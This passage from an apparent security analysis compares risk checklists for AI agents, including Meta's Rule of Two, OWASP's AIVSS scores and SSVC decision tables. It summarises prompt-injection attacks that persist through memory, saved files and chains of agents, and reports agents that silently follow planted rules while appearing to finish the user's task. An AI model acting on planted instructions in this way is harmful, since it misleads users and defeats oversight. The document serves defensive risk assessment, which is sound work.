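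In this example, the company could repair the tally by giving the seven extra items no weight. The Rule of Two is harder to imitate, because two of its properties contain an "or". Take an agent that reads outsiders' text, and let p, s, e and c be the points for private data, sensitive systems, external communication and change of state. The rule flags an agent with p and e, and one with s and c, so both pairs must reach the cut-off k:

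p + e ≥ k and s + c ≥ k, so p + s + e + c ≥ 2k.

It passes an agent with only p and s, and one with only e and c, so both of these pairs must fall short:

p + s < k and e + c < k, so p + s + e + c < 2k.

Both conclusions can't be true. No choice of weights and cut-off can therefore reproduce the rule, however much incident data a company collects.

A tally may work better for other harms. An agent can delete the wrong file without an attacker, and broader access, longer memory and weaker supervision could each make such an accident somewhat more likely. A company could use an all-of rule for data theft and a separate tally for accidents.

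### Two agents with the same AIVSS sum

In AIVSS, OWASP describes an agent's properties as "force multipliers" for technical flaws, but the formula adds the properties together before applying them. Two very different agents can therefore receive the same uplift. Email-Bot, which has all three of Meta's properties, has a sum of 5.0. Imagine an internal report writer that reads the company's own records and drafts a monthly summary. A person signs off every draft. Its scores are:

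- 1 each for non-determinism, opacity, persistence and multi-agent, because its wording varies widely, nobody can trace its reasoning, it keeps a long-term memory and it works with many other agents
- 0.5 each for language and context
- 0 for autonomy, tools, identity and self-modification

These also add up to 5.0. The report writer can reach private data, but it reads nothing from outsiders and can't send anything out. If both agents had a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, both would score 7.4, which is rated High.

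A defender of AIVSS could reply that the CVSS score is supposed to account for exposure and impact, so the two flaws would not both score 5.0. The scheme's instructions support this reply. OWASP requires CVSS 4.0, which rates damage to the compromised system separately from damage to other systems. When rating damage to other systems, OWASP tells reviewers to consider everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, the tasks it delegates and its messages to other agents.

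Suppose the reviewer therefore gives Email-Bot's flaw a CVSS score of 8.0 and the report writer's flaw 2.0. With the default settings, Email-Bot gets 9.0, which is Critical, and the report writer gets 5.9, which is Medium. The reply works for this pair, although the difference of six points has shrunk to about three. With a sum of 5.0, the formula simplifies to

AIVSS = 4.85 + 0.515 × CVSS,

so almost half of any difference in exposure disappears. With a sum of 9.0, it becomes

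AIVSS = 8.73 + 0.127 × CVSS.

With this higher sum, two agents with the same CVSS scores as before, 8.0 and 2.0, would get 9.7 and 9.0. Both are Critical, so OWASP would treat them as equivalent. The more properties an agent has, the less its exposure affects the result. For data theft, exposure should matter more as properties are added, because the other properties should add nothing to the score if the attacker has no way in.

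The reply also leaves the hardest work to the reviewer. CVSS rates a specific flaw, so before using the formula, the reviewer must work out how an attack would move through the agent. Tools and links to other agents then count twice, once in the CVSS score and again in the tally.

### Can two properties do harm on their own?

The Rule of Two assumes that an agent with any two of the properties is tolerable without the third. Meta's original diagram labelled each overlap between two properties "safe". In the *Prompt injection* section of his weblog, Willison (2025) objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

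Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but it has no access to sensitive systems. His example was an agent confined to a sandbox or isolated from production. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reading preserves the logic by broadening property B. A system is sensitive if a change to it could do serious harm, and an agent that can make the change has B. The reviewer must then decide which systems are sensitive. For example, an agent might read public comments and reply from the company's official account. It holds no private data, so a hurried reviewer might record only A and C and let it run unsupervised. An instruction planted in a comment could still make it publish something damaging. On Ayzenberg's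 reading, the official account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties.

Untrusted input and private data can also do harm without any outward action by the agent. In 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, approves of it because it uses fixed rules instead of an AI's judgement to stop data from being sent out. But OpenAI warns that planted text could still make ChatGPT's answers less accurate. If an answer names the wrong bank account and the user pays it, the user has performed the outward action. Meta's rule excludes misinformation as a less serious outcome, but misinformation that leads to a large payment to a criminal would be serious.

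It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is able to send data out. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load images from outside websites and leak data, even though emailing the user seems harmless.

When an agent has only the remaining pair, private data and outward action, the risk left is its own mistakes. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that information can escape without an attacker. A cooperative agent might pass a sensitive value from one tool to another because its task seemed to call for it.

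A checklist can also overstate the risk, because an agent with all three properties may be hard to attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that blocks dangerous actions without asking the user. Willison reports that in a test Anthropic commissioned of this mode, testers made 720 attempts across 72 prompt-injection scenarios, and none succeeded against Anthropic's three latest models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. If repeated attempts at one scenario count as a single test, it could be as high as about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package on the instructions of a project it trusts.

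If this resistance holds up against attackers who adapt to it, the all-of rule will flag more and more agents that are safe from prompt injection. The same announcement gives a reason to doubt the effectiveness of the supervision that Meta requires for agents with all three properties. Among 1,053 paid testers who each saw one clearly dangerous command during a session, only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

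### Does a new session break the path?

Meta's session limit protects an agent only if planted text does not reach the next session. Four studies from 2026 tested ways that planted text could get there.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) and *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) examine long-term memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan et al., 2026) examines files that one task leaves behind for the next. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) describes tampering with a live installation of OpenClaw, a popular personal agent connected to real email and payment services. In all four studies, the researchers always started a new session before checking whether the attack had worked, except in one type of attack on OpenClaw.

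| Study | What carried over | Size of test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemHarmBench* | Long-term memory | 288 cases, four pairings of agent and model | Agents that had saved a planted rule followed it in 59% to 76% of later decisions |
| *MemoryDojo* | Long-term memory, in five designs | 155 sequences of tasks | Attacks worked through all five designs, at very different rates |
| Liao and colleagues | Files and database records | 270 cases, seven models | Attacks succeeded through the saved material in 36% to 61% of cases |
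| *Your Agent, Their Asset* | Memory, settings or installed skills | 12 scenarios, four models | Average success rose from 24.6% to between 64% and 74% |

These rates are not estimates of how often a company's agents will come to harm. The *MemHarmBench* figures count only agents that had saved the planted rule, and the researchers made saving more likely by asking the agents to adopt a working convention. If agents saved the rule half the time, the overall rate would be about 30% to 38%. Liao and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls two of the agent's skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. One skill wrote the harmful material and the other told the agent to use it. The OpenClaw test used models from early 2026, and newer ones may resist better, but even the most resistant of the four models tested went from 10% without tampering to between 33% and 55% with it.

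Users may not notice anything wrong. In about 56% of the *MemHarmBench* cases in which the agent had saved a planted rule, it made the choice the attacker wanted, completed the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour. In one example, the user asks for a routine expense summary and receives a complete one that names the wrong company for reimbursement.

Deleting the original entry may not help either. Yang and colleagues describe how an agent that acts on a planted instruction can record what it did, leaving a second memory that contains the instruction. Searching saved files for suspicious commands can also miss attacks. Liao and colleagues tried three kinds of attack, and the one that passed through saved files most successfully relied on false facts, such as marking an open problem as resolved.

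Better records of where material came from can block this kind of attack. Liao and colleagues built a defence that reminds the agent which skill produced a file and reviews the agent's actions before they run. The success rate of attacks through saved material fell from 54.8% to 10.0%, and the agents completed more of their legitimate tasks. In the OpenClaw test, the researchers told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or settings. The share of harmful changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate updates that got through also fell, from 100% to at most 13%.

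Under the Rule of Two, saved files, like memory, therefore count as untrusted input unless the company can trace their sources. An agent that reads one stranger's email and saves notes about it keeps property A in every later session until someone clears the notes. Meta doesn't specify whether "change state" includes an agent's own memory. If it does, an assistant that reads all mail, can search private messages and saves notes has all three properties, even though it can't send anything.

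### Paths that run through several agents

The same problem arises when agents work together. Suppose one agent reads customers' messages and sends summaries to a second, which looks up private records and sends its findings to a third, which sends email. Each agent has only one of Meta's properties and satisfies the rule on its own, but together they have all three. TrustX ARC gives a group the highest tier among its members, so it can also miss a danger that no single member poses. One of the five main attack paths in *SoK* is a compromised agent sending malicious instructions to its peers.

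Separating agents does work if very little can pass between them. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write, without reading them. A second agent, which has no network connection or access to the first agent's files, reads each report and answers whether it describes a fault in a particular component. A program reduces the answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear", and only that word reaches the first agent.

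A planted instruction could still take over the reader, but it could only change which of the three words the reader outputs. An attacker might get attention for a false bug report, but couldn't tell the first agent to do anything else. If the reader passed on a free-text summary instead, the summary could include the instruction. A reviewer who wants to treat the two agents separately must therefore check what can pass between them as well as what each can access.

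### When the agent changes after the review

A Chromium policy for browser code inspired Meta's rule. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that combines three properties, which Willison (2025) quotes in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Code written in a safe language stays that way until a programmer submits a change, and the team can check it again then.

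An agent can gain a property without such a moment. Willison's example is a connector for the database service Supabase, which could supply all three parts of the trifecta. Read-only mode stops it from writing to the database, which closes the route by which data leaves in the attack he describes. Turning write access back on would reopen that route, and whoever did so might not know that a security review had depended on the setting.

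An all-of rule is especially sensitive to such changes, because an agent with exactly two properties needs only one more to become dangerous. These agents make up three-eighths of all agents in the table of eight combinations. Suppose each has a 5% chance per month of gaining its missing property through an update. After a year, about 46% of them (1 − 0.95¹²) would have all three, although their paperwork would still list two.

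The company could repeat the review after every change. This would take less work if tools declared which of the three properties they supply, as Meta suggests. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) presents software that sorts MCP tools in a similar way, by whether they take in outside content, collect private data or disclose it. The software reads each tool's description, then runs the tool to confirm what it can do. With labels like these, a program could recalculate an agent's properties whenever someone adds or updates a tool.

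A replaced model is harder to label because its behaviour may change while its list of tools stays the same. The targeted reruns that Zhao and colleagues recommend can help, and in their sandbox these reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test. But tests that started from a clean state gave wrong predictions for a workspace with shared contents. A company could make the same mistake if it tests a new model in an empty environment when the real agent has inherited months of saved files.

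### Mapping the paths

A fuller alternative to a checklist is to map how information and commands can move through an agent. Security specialists do this for networks with attack graphs, which show the possible routes from a first break-in to the attacker's goal. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes ATAG, which extends the 2005 attack-graph tool MulVAL to AI agents.

In such a graph, each node is a component, such as an inbox, a tool or a memory store, and each arrow shows that one component can affect another. A reviewer or a program then looks for a route that starts where outsiders can write and ends at an action that could do harm. The bug-sorting system from *L3M* shows why this is more precise than the all-of rule. The system as a whole might have all three properties, but the graph would show that only one word can pass from the reader to the agent with access.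 A graph can also include memory, files and other agents, which the session limit leaves out.

Building the graph from pairs of tools keeps the work manageable. *X-AgentRed* (2026) draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's effect can satisfy a condition the second needs to run. For 20 tools, this takes 20 × 19 = 380 checks, whereas checking every sequence of four different tools would take 116,280. An arrow doesn't guarantee that the route works, because the second tool may have other conditions.

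In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a graph to investigate past incidents. It links an agent's fixed parts, such as its tools and memory, to a record of its goals, reasoning and actions. The investigator finds where the suspicious content entered, traces it back to its source, follows its effects forward and checks whether the actions were authorised. The researchers used the graph to reconstruct attacks that crossed sessions and agents, but they evaluated it on only four scenarios.

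The evidence is better on finding attack paths before an agent goes into use. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's code and settings, marks possible weaknesses and safeguards on a graph, and searches for paths from outside inputs to sensitive operations. The program then tries each path on the running agent while the agent's own defences are on. The researchers applied it to five popular coding agents.

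| Agent | Marked weaknesses | Candidate paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |

Goose had almost ten times as many weaknesses as Roo-Code but only two more confirmed vulnerabilities. Among the four agents other than Goose, the one with the most weaknesses had the fewest confirmed vulnerabilities, and the one with the fewest weaknesses had the most. Five agents are too few to establish a pattern, and a weakness in code differs from a property on a checklist. Still, the number of weaknesses would have been a poor guide to which of these four agents to repair first.

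The program also found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, with no false alarms. The AI model it was built on found at most two when used alone. The program still missed the other five, so a clean result doesn't prove that an agent is safe.

This analysis took about 40 minutes per agent on a powerful server, plus time for security experts to check the findings. It also required the agent's source code and a safe place to run it, which a company may not have for an agent it buys. Drawing the graph without running the agent is much faster. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), software analysed the code of 67 agent projects in 50.8 minutes, or about 45 seconds each. But analysing code alone can't show which paths work. When Lv and colleagues tried an existing tool of this type on Langflow, a program for building agents, it found none of the 11 vulnerabilities that their own method confirmed.

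If each full analysis takes 40 minutes, a company with 1,000 agents would need about four weeks of continuous computing to analyse them all once. If its agents were spread evenly over the eight combinations, analysing only the 125 with all three properties would take about three and a half days. This shortcut depends on accurate answers about each agent's properties, because an agent that receives untrusted input through an overlooked memory or a neighbouring agent would be left out of the analysis.

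## Where should the cut-off lie?

A company that can't analyse every agent in detail has to decide how worrying a checklist result must be to justify a closer look. The right cut-off depends on how much harm could come from missing a risky agent and how much effort would be wasted on analysing a safe one.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a serious incident costs 100, and a review always prevents the incident. Reviewing a harmless agent wastes 1 unit. Missing a dangerous agent costs 99 more than reviewing it would have, because the review itself would have cost 1. If p is an agent's chance of causing serious harm, a review is worthwhile when

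p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a needless review.

Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p > cost of a needless review ÷ (cost of a needless review + cost of a miss).

With costs of 1 and 99, the break-even probability is 1%, so the company should review an agent with a 2% chance of causing serious harm, even though 98 out of 100 such reviews would find nothing. If reviews prevented only three-quarters of incidents, the break-even probability would rise to 1 ÷ 75, or about 1.3%.

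Psychologists get the same result from signal detection theory, which they first used to study perception. The theory separates how well someone can tell a signal from noise from how readily they report a signal. As Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer explain in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (2011), the best cut-off depends on costs and base rates. Applied to agents, their formula is

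(cost of a needless review ÷ cost of a miss) × (harmless agents ÷ dangerous agents).

The company should flag an agent if its answers are more common among dangerous agents than among harmless ones by at least this factor. With the costs above and a base rate of 1%, the factor is (1 ÷ 99) × (99 ÷ 1) = 1, so any answers more common among dangerous agents justify a review. With a base rate of 0.1%, the factor is about 10. A better checklist leads to fewer mistakes, but it doesn't change how strong the evidence must be.

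### A screen for 1,000 agents

In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 agents, 20 were dangerous. If only 10 are dangerous, a rule with the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (80%) flags 9 of them and misses 1. It also flags 198 of the 990 harmless agents, so only about 4% of the 207 flagged agents are dangerous, compared with about 0.13% of the 793 agents that pass.

This rule is a good first screen when the break-even probability is 1%, because the flagged agents are above 1% and the others are below it. Reviewing the flagged agents costs 207 units and the missed agent costs 100, for a total of 307. Reviewing every agent would cost 1,000, and so would reviewing none.

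Whether the same rule is worth using depends on how much a miss costs compared with a needless review. The rule flags 22 harmless agents for each dangerous one it catches, so if a miss costs less than 22 times as much as a needless review, the company would save money by reviewing no agents. The agents that pass include 792 harmless ones and 1 dangerous one, so if a miss costs more than 792 times as much, the company should review every agent.

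The rule is also a poor basis for a final decision, because refusing an agent loses the company more than reviewing it does. If each agent is worth 20 units to the company, refusing all 207 would lose 4,140 units to prevent incident losses of 900 units. The break-even probability for refusal is 20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 20%, far above 4%.

If the rule is a tally, the company can find the best cut-off by looking at the agents with each score. In the invented figures below, a cut-off of 3 gives the rule just described.

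| Cut-off | Agents reviewed | Dangerous agents missed | Share dangerous among agents with exactly this score | Total cost if an incident costs 50 | If it costs 100 | If it costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 0% | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 470 | 0 | 0.4% | 470 | 470 | 470 |
| 3 | 207 | 1 | 1.4% | 257 | 307 | 707 |
| 4 | 65 | 3 | 7.7% | 215 | 365 | 1,565 |
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 23% | 363 | 713 | 3,513 |

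The cheapest cut-off is 4 if an incident costs 50 units, 3 if it costs 100 and 2 if it costs 500. In each case, it is the lowest score at which the share of dangerous agents exceeds the break-even probability (2%, 1% and 0.2% respectively). The average share among all flagged agents can be misleading. When the break-even probability is 2%, agents that score exactly 3 aren't worth reviewing, even though 4% of all agents flagged by a cut-off of 3 are dangerous.

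Most companies have too few incidents to fill in this table. They can still estimate the two costs, then ask their experts whether the probability that an agent with a given score will cause serious harm is above or below the break-even probability.

### When one high rating is enough

An any-of rule sets the lowest possible cut-off, and every item added to the list makes it easier to reach. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, for example, puts an agent in its top tier if any of twelve ratings is high. If each rating is high in a share q of agents, independently of the others, the top tier contains

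1 − (1 − q)¹²

of all agents. The table compares this with a rule that requires two high ratings.

| Share of agents rated high on each item | Top tier if one high rating is enough | Top tier if two are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 12% |
| 10% | 72% | 34% |
| 20% | 93% | 73% |

When 93% of agents are in the top tier, the tier no longer helps the security team decide where to look. A longer list makes this worse. If each rating is high in 5% of agents, increasing the number of ratings from twelve to twenty would grow the top tier from 46% to 64% of agents.

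Correlation between ratings reduces the effect, because the high ratings are then concentrated in fewer agents. For example, an agent that can reach other companies' systems probably also has more ways to send data out. If each rating is high for 30% of the most powerful fifth of agents and 5% of the rest, it is still high for 10% of agents overall, but the top tier contains 56% of agents instead of the 72% it would contain if ratings were independent. If only the most powerful fifth ever received high ratings, the top tier couldn't exceed 20%.

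A large top tier may be acceptable when missing a dangerous agent is very costly. ARC's designers wanted to be as risk-averse as possible, and a rule requiring two high ratings would miss an agent that is dangerous for only one reason. In the company with 1,000 agents, suppose an any-of rule catches all 10 dangerous agents but also flags 72% of the harmless ones, about 710. The company would then have to review 720 agents, 513 more than with the tally and a cut-off of 3, to catch one more dangerous agent. The extra reviews are worthwhile only if an incident costs more than 513 times as much as a review.

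This may be true of agents that control hospital equipment, but probably not of agents that book meeting rooms. ARC's controls for high-risk agents, such as outside validation, also cost much more than a short review, so they are justified only if an incident would be correspondingly more expensive.

### How a tree's exits set its cut-off

A fast-and-frugal tree has no score, so its cut-off depends on whether the exits before the last question flag agents or pass them. Three questions in a fixed order allow four trees. From most to fewest alarms, their exits at the first two questions are:

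- **flag, flag:** a yes to any question flags the agent, as in an any-of rule
- **flag, pass:** a yes to the first question, or to both of the others, flags it
- **pass, flag:** a yes to the first question and at least one of the others flags it
- **pass, pass:** only a yes to all three flags it, as in an all-of rule

Each tree flags every agent that the next one flags, and usually some others. It therefore catches at least as many dangerous agents and raises at least as many false alarms on any data set. Luan and colleagues prove that the order of longer trees depends only on the first exit where they differ. A five-question tree with exits of flag, pass, pass, pass flags at least as many agents as one with pass, flag, flag, flag, even though the first has one flag exit and the second has three.

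The first exit in the Michigan heart-attack tree is a flag, which sends the patient to coronary care, and the second is a pass, which sends the patient to a regular bed. Luan and colleagues compared the four possible trees on the 89 patients whose data the Michigan researchers had used to build theirs. The flag-pass and flag-flag trees both sent every patient who needed coronary care there, but flag-flag raised more false alarms. The other two trees missed some patients. The Michigan researchers had therefore chosen the tree with the fewest false alarms among those that missed nobody, although it could still miss patients in a new group.

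The order of the questions doesn't affect the verdict in a flag-flag or pass-pass tree. In the other two trees, the choice of first question matters, but swapping the last two changes nothing. In simulations, Luan and colleagues found that these trees generally distinguished best between the two groups when the strongest question came first.

The simulated trees distinguished the groups about as well as a majority vote over three questions, which is a tally with a cut-off of 2. The trees used an average of 1.75 questions per case. The majority vote used an average of 2.36 rather than all three, because it could stop once two answers agreed. A statistical model that used all the information did better than both when it was given the strength of each cue. When the models had to learn from past cases, the statistical model did better than the simpler rules only with about 200 cases.

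Medical studies also support trees when data are scarce. According to *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction*, several of these studies found that trees made more accurate diagnoses than doctors or more complex models, especially after training on few patients. Luan and colleagues cite a comparison across 30 tasks in which trees trained on small samples performed nearly as well as logistic regression and a complex decision tree.

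### A three-question tree for agents

The example tree in the first section has questions about unapproved actions, outsiders' text and irreversible actions, in that order. The exit at the first question is "pass", and the exit at the second is "flag". The table compares all four versions of the tree on another invented set of 1,000 agents, 10 of them dangerous. The last column uses the four example agents from the first section.

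| Exits | Agents flagged | Dangerous agents missed | Cheapest when an incident costs | Example agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass | 34 | 6 | About 9 to 31 reviews | Inbox assistant that sends replies |
| pass, flag | 127 | 3 | 31 to 71 reviews | The same, plus the coding agent |
| flag, pass | 269 | 1 | 71 to 281 reviews | The same, plus the room-booking agent |
| flag, flag | 550 | 0 | More than 281 reviews | All four, including the drafting assistant |

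The ranges come from comparing neighbouring rows. Changing the exits from "pass, flag" to "flag, pass" adds 142 reviews and catches two more dangerous agents, so the change is worthwhile if preventing one incident is worth more than 71 reviews.

A company without incident data couldn't calculate these ranges, but it would still know that each step down the table can only flag more agents. If the security team has time for more reviews after an incident, it can change one exit without rewriting the questions.

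Trees can also be adjusted more finely than tallies. With five questions, a tally has only five possible cut-offs, but a tree has 16 possible combinations of exits. In one example from Luan and colleagues, adding two weak questions to three strong ones made these 16 combinations available but barely improved the tree's ability to distinguish the two groups.

### Decision tables for software vulnerabilities

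Software-security teams face a similar problem when they have more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once. Many organisations prioritise using CVSS scores. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposes an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses decision trees to choose an action. The paper presents the trees as a hypothesis for others to test.

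The version from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) has four questions:

- Is there no known way to exploit the flaw, a public demonstration, or an active attack?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control of the affected component?
- Is the potential damage to essential services and public well-being low, medium or high?

These answers make 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations, each with its own outcome. Every path covers all four questions, so this is a lookup table laid out as a tree, not a fast-and-frugal tree. Unlike a tally, it can rate a combination of answers as dangerous even when none of them is dangerous alone.

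| Outcome | What CISA recommends | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Fix within the standard update schedule | 18 |
| Track* | The same, but possibly with closer monitoring | 4 |
| Attend | Involve supervisors and fix sooner than the standard schedule | 10 |
| Act | Involve senior leaders and fix as soon as possible | 4 |

All four combinations that lead to Act involve an active attack. A flaw that gives attackers total control, is easy to automate and could do medium damage gets only Track if there is no known way to exploit it. It gets Track* after a public demonstration and Act once attacks begin.

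CISA doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer. Instead, the analyst makes the most reasonable assumption based on past events, and that assumption can decide the outcome. A company using this approach for agents would need to agree on default answers, because assuming the worst would lower the cut-off.

*Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance*, by CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, recommends keeping SSVC's questions and definitions fixed while adapting other parts of the process. A bank and a school could answer the questions about a flaw in the same way but assign it different outcomes, because an attack would cost them different amounts.

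#### The draft for agents

CERT/CC's website also has an unfinished SSVC version of AIVSS. It starts with twelve properties of an agent, such as autonomy, tool use and memory. Each property has three values, so a single table would need 3¹² = 531,441 rows. ahouseholder (2025), in *[WIP] AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, avoids this by dividing the properties into three groups of four. Each group needs only 81 rows, and two further tables of 27 rows each turn the results into a priority, for a total of 297 rows.

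The three groups cover the agent's power to act, its ability to adapt to its surroundings and the predictability of its behaviour. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* combines them into three types of agent:

- a copilot, which is heavily constrained and works under human oversight
- a specialist, which has significant autonomy in a defined area
- a prime mover, which has broad autonomy and can direct other systems

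The company classifies the whole agent and repeats this after major changes, instead of scoring its properties again for every vulnerability.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS* then combines the type with the state of exploitation and the damage a compromise could do. Of the 27 combinations, 1 leads to "defer", 7 to "scheduled", 11 to "out-of-cycle" and 8 to "immediate". "Defer" means not acting at present, according to CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*.

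The draft sets a lower threshold for urgent action than CISA's table. It calls for action outside the normal schedule in 19 of its 27 combinations (70%), compared with 14 of 36 (39%) in CISA's table. These percentages count rows, and some rows will describe many more real flaws than others. But the draft assigns "immediate" to any flaw in a prime mover that could do critical damage, even if there is no known way to exploit it, whereas CISA reserves its highest priority for active attacks.

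A reviewer might rate Email-Bot as having extensive power to act, some controlled connections to its surroundings and partly predictable behaviour. These ratings would make it a specialist. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the priority is "out-of-cycle" when only one user's data is at risk, and "immediate" when a major business function is at risk.

Even if every email required approval, and this reduced Email-Bot's power to act to the lowest level, the table would still class it as a specialist. Yet the draft describes a copilot as the type that requires human oversight.

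### Screening first, then analysing in detail

A company can avoid relying on a single cut-off by using a coarse screen to choose which agents to examine in detail, and refusing or redesigning agents only after that examination. OWASP recommends a similar approach, in which an agent's rating of High, Moderate or Low determines how deeply the company reviews it, whether specialists attack it in tests and whether senior managers must approve its release.

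Suppose specialists analyse the 207 agents flagged by the tally, and they identify 90% of the dangerous ones and clear 95% of the harmless ones. About 8 dangerous and 10 harmless agents remain flagged. About 45% of these are dangerous, compared with only 4% of those flagged by the tally alone, and this is well above the 20% needed to justify refusal.

The screen also saves time. A program like Lv and colleagues' would need about six days to search the 207 flagged agents for attack paths, instead of four weeks to search all 1,000.

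The second stage can't correct the screen's misses, because nobody analyses the agents that passed. Together the two stages catch only 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of dangerous agents. Lowering the tally's cut-off from 3 to 2 would send all 10 dangerous agents to the specialists, who would catch 9 of them on average instead of about 8. It would also require 263 more analyses. If each analysis costs 1 unit, the change is worthwhile when an incident costs more than about 290 units.

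The second stage also needs evidence that the checklist didn't provide. If the specialists only reread the checklist answers, they will tend to flag the same harmless agents again. If they try an attack on the running agent, they may find that it is blocked by a safeguard the checklist doesn't cover.

The company can also examine riskier agents more closely. In the tree example, about 12% of the 34 agents with three yes answers are dangerous, compared with 0.4% of the 281 that only the flag-flag tree catches. The first group could get a full attack test, while a short conversation with the owner may be enough for the second.

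## How are checklists gamed, and which rules resist it?

If a low score means a short conversation and a high score means a full attack test, the team that owns an agent has a reason to want a low score. It can get one by making the agent safer. For example, removing the inbox assistant's permission to send mail without approval reduces the risk and changes the answer to question 3 from yes to no. But the team can also game the checklist by changing the answer without reducing the risk, perhaps by arguing that a standing rule for routine replies counts as approval.

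Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A property belongs on a checklist because it is correlated with harm, and that correlation weakens if teams change their answers without changing their agents. The psychologists' datasets on cities and students don't show this effect, since nobody in the 83 German cities gained anything from a researcher's ranking.

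### When a false answer pays

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. In the basic model, the assessor publishes a rule, and the assessed party then changes a property if

gain from a better verdict > cost of the change.

If several changes would get it a better verdict, the assessed party picks the one that leaves it best off. The model doesn't distinguish honest changes from dishonest ones, so the party gives a false answer whenever that is the easiest way to improve the verdict.

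The assistant that only drafts replies and keeps a memory has three yes answers out of five, so the example tally flags it. Suppose a review would delay its launch by 10 working days. The costs below are invented.

| What the team does | Cost in days | Net gain in days | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the review | 0 | 0 | None until the review |
| Limits the assistant to trusted senders | 15 | −5 | Falls |
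| Switches off the memory | 6 | 4 | Falls |
| Calls the memory a "cache" and answers no | 1 | 9 | None |

A team that cares only about avoiding the delay a checklist causes will rename its agent's memory so that the checklist item about memory no longer seems to apply. Many engineers wouldn't do this, but it is most tempting when the item's wording is vague enough for the new name to seem fair.

A few such answers can damage a screen. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents and a tally with a cut-off of 3, 142 agents scored exactly 3, and two of them were dangerous. If the teams behind half of those 142 each hide one property, the company reviews 136 agents instead of 207. If both dangerous agents are among those that avoid review, the rule catches seven of the ten dangerous agents instead of nine. This is quite possible, since teams with powerful agents may have the most to gain from avoiding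 a review. With an incident cost of 100 units, the total cost rises from 307 to 436, even though the company reviews fewer agents.

The company could respond by lowering the cut-off to 2, which would catch an agent with three properties even if its team hid one. But most of the added burden would fall on honest teams, because an agent with two properties would be reviewed only if its team reported both.

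### Routes to a better verdict

The simplest way to game a checklist is to redefine one of its properties. Meta's property B depends on which systems count as sensitive, and a team can count everyone on a mailing list as "trusted senders". In AIVSS, an agent with broad, powerful tools scores 1 for tools, while one tightly limited to an approved list scores 0.5. A team could approve so many tools that the list limits very little and still claim the lower score.

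A team can also lower its score by splitting one agent into several. Suppose it divides Email-Bot into one agent that reads mail and another that sends it. The reading agent keeps the flaw, a tendency to obey instructions in incoming mail. Its AIVSS scores for autonomy and tools fall from 1 to 0, and working with one other agent adds 0.5, so its sum falls from 5.0 to 3.5. If the CVSS score stays at 5.0, the final score falls from 7.4 (High) to 6.7 (Medium). But if the reading agent passes free text to the sending agent, an attacker can do as much as before. OWASP's instruction to count everything a compromised agent can reach should raise the CVSS score and reverse some of the drop, if the reviewer knows the two agents are connected.

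Some teams will lower a score only until it falls just below a threshold. OWASP advises companies to treat scores of 6.8 and 7.2 differently because they fall on either side of the 7.0 boundary. It also lets agents with a lower risk classification go through a streamlined approval. Both recommendations are reasonable, but together they reward teams most for moving a score from just above 7.0 to just below it. A company can look for this by plotting its scores. If many findings score 6.8 or 6.9 and few score 7.0 or 7.1, it has reason to check the ones just below 7.0.

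The remaining route is to claim a safeguard that nobody has shown to work.

### The mitigation label in AIVSS

AIVSS multiplies the whole score by a mitigation factor, so calling the mitigation strong lowers the score for OWASP's tool misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6. No finding with this label can score above 6.7, and the High band starts at 7.0, so even the most severe flaw in the most powerful agent can't reach it.

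OWASP scored all ten of its worked examples without mitigation. Applying the other two labels to the same examples gives these bands:

| Mitigation label | Factor | Critical | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 1.00 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Partial | 0.83 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Strong | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

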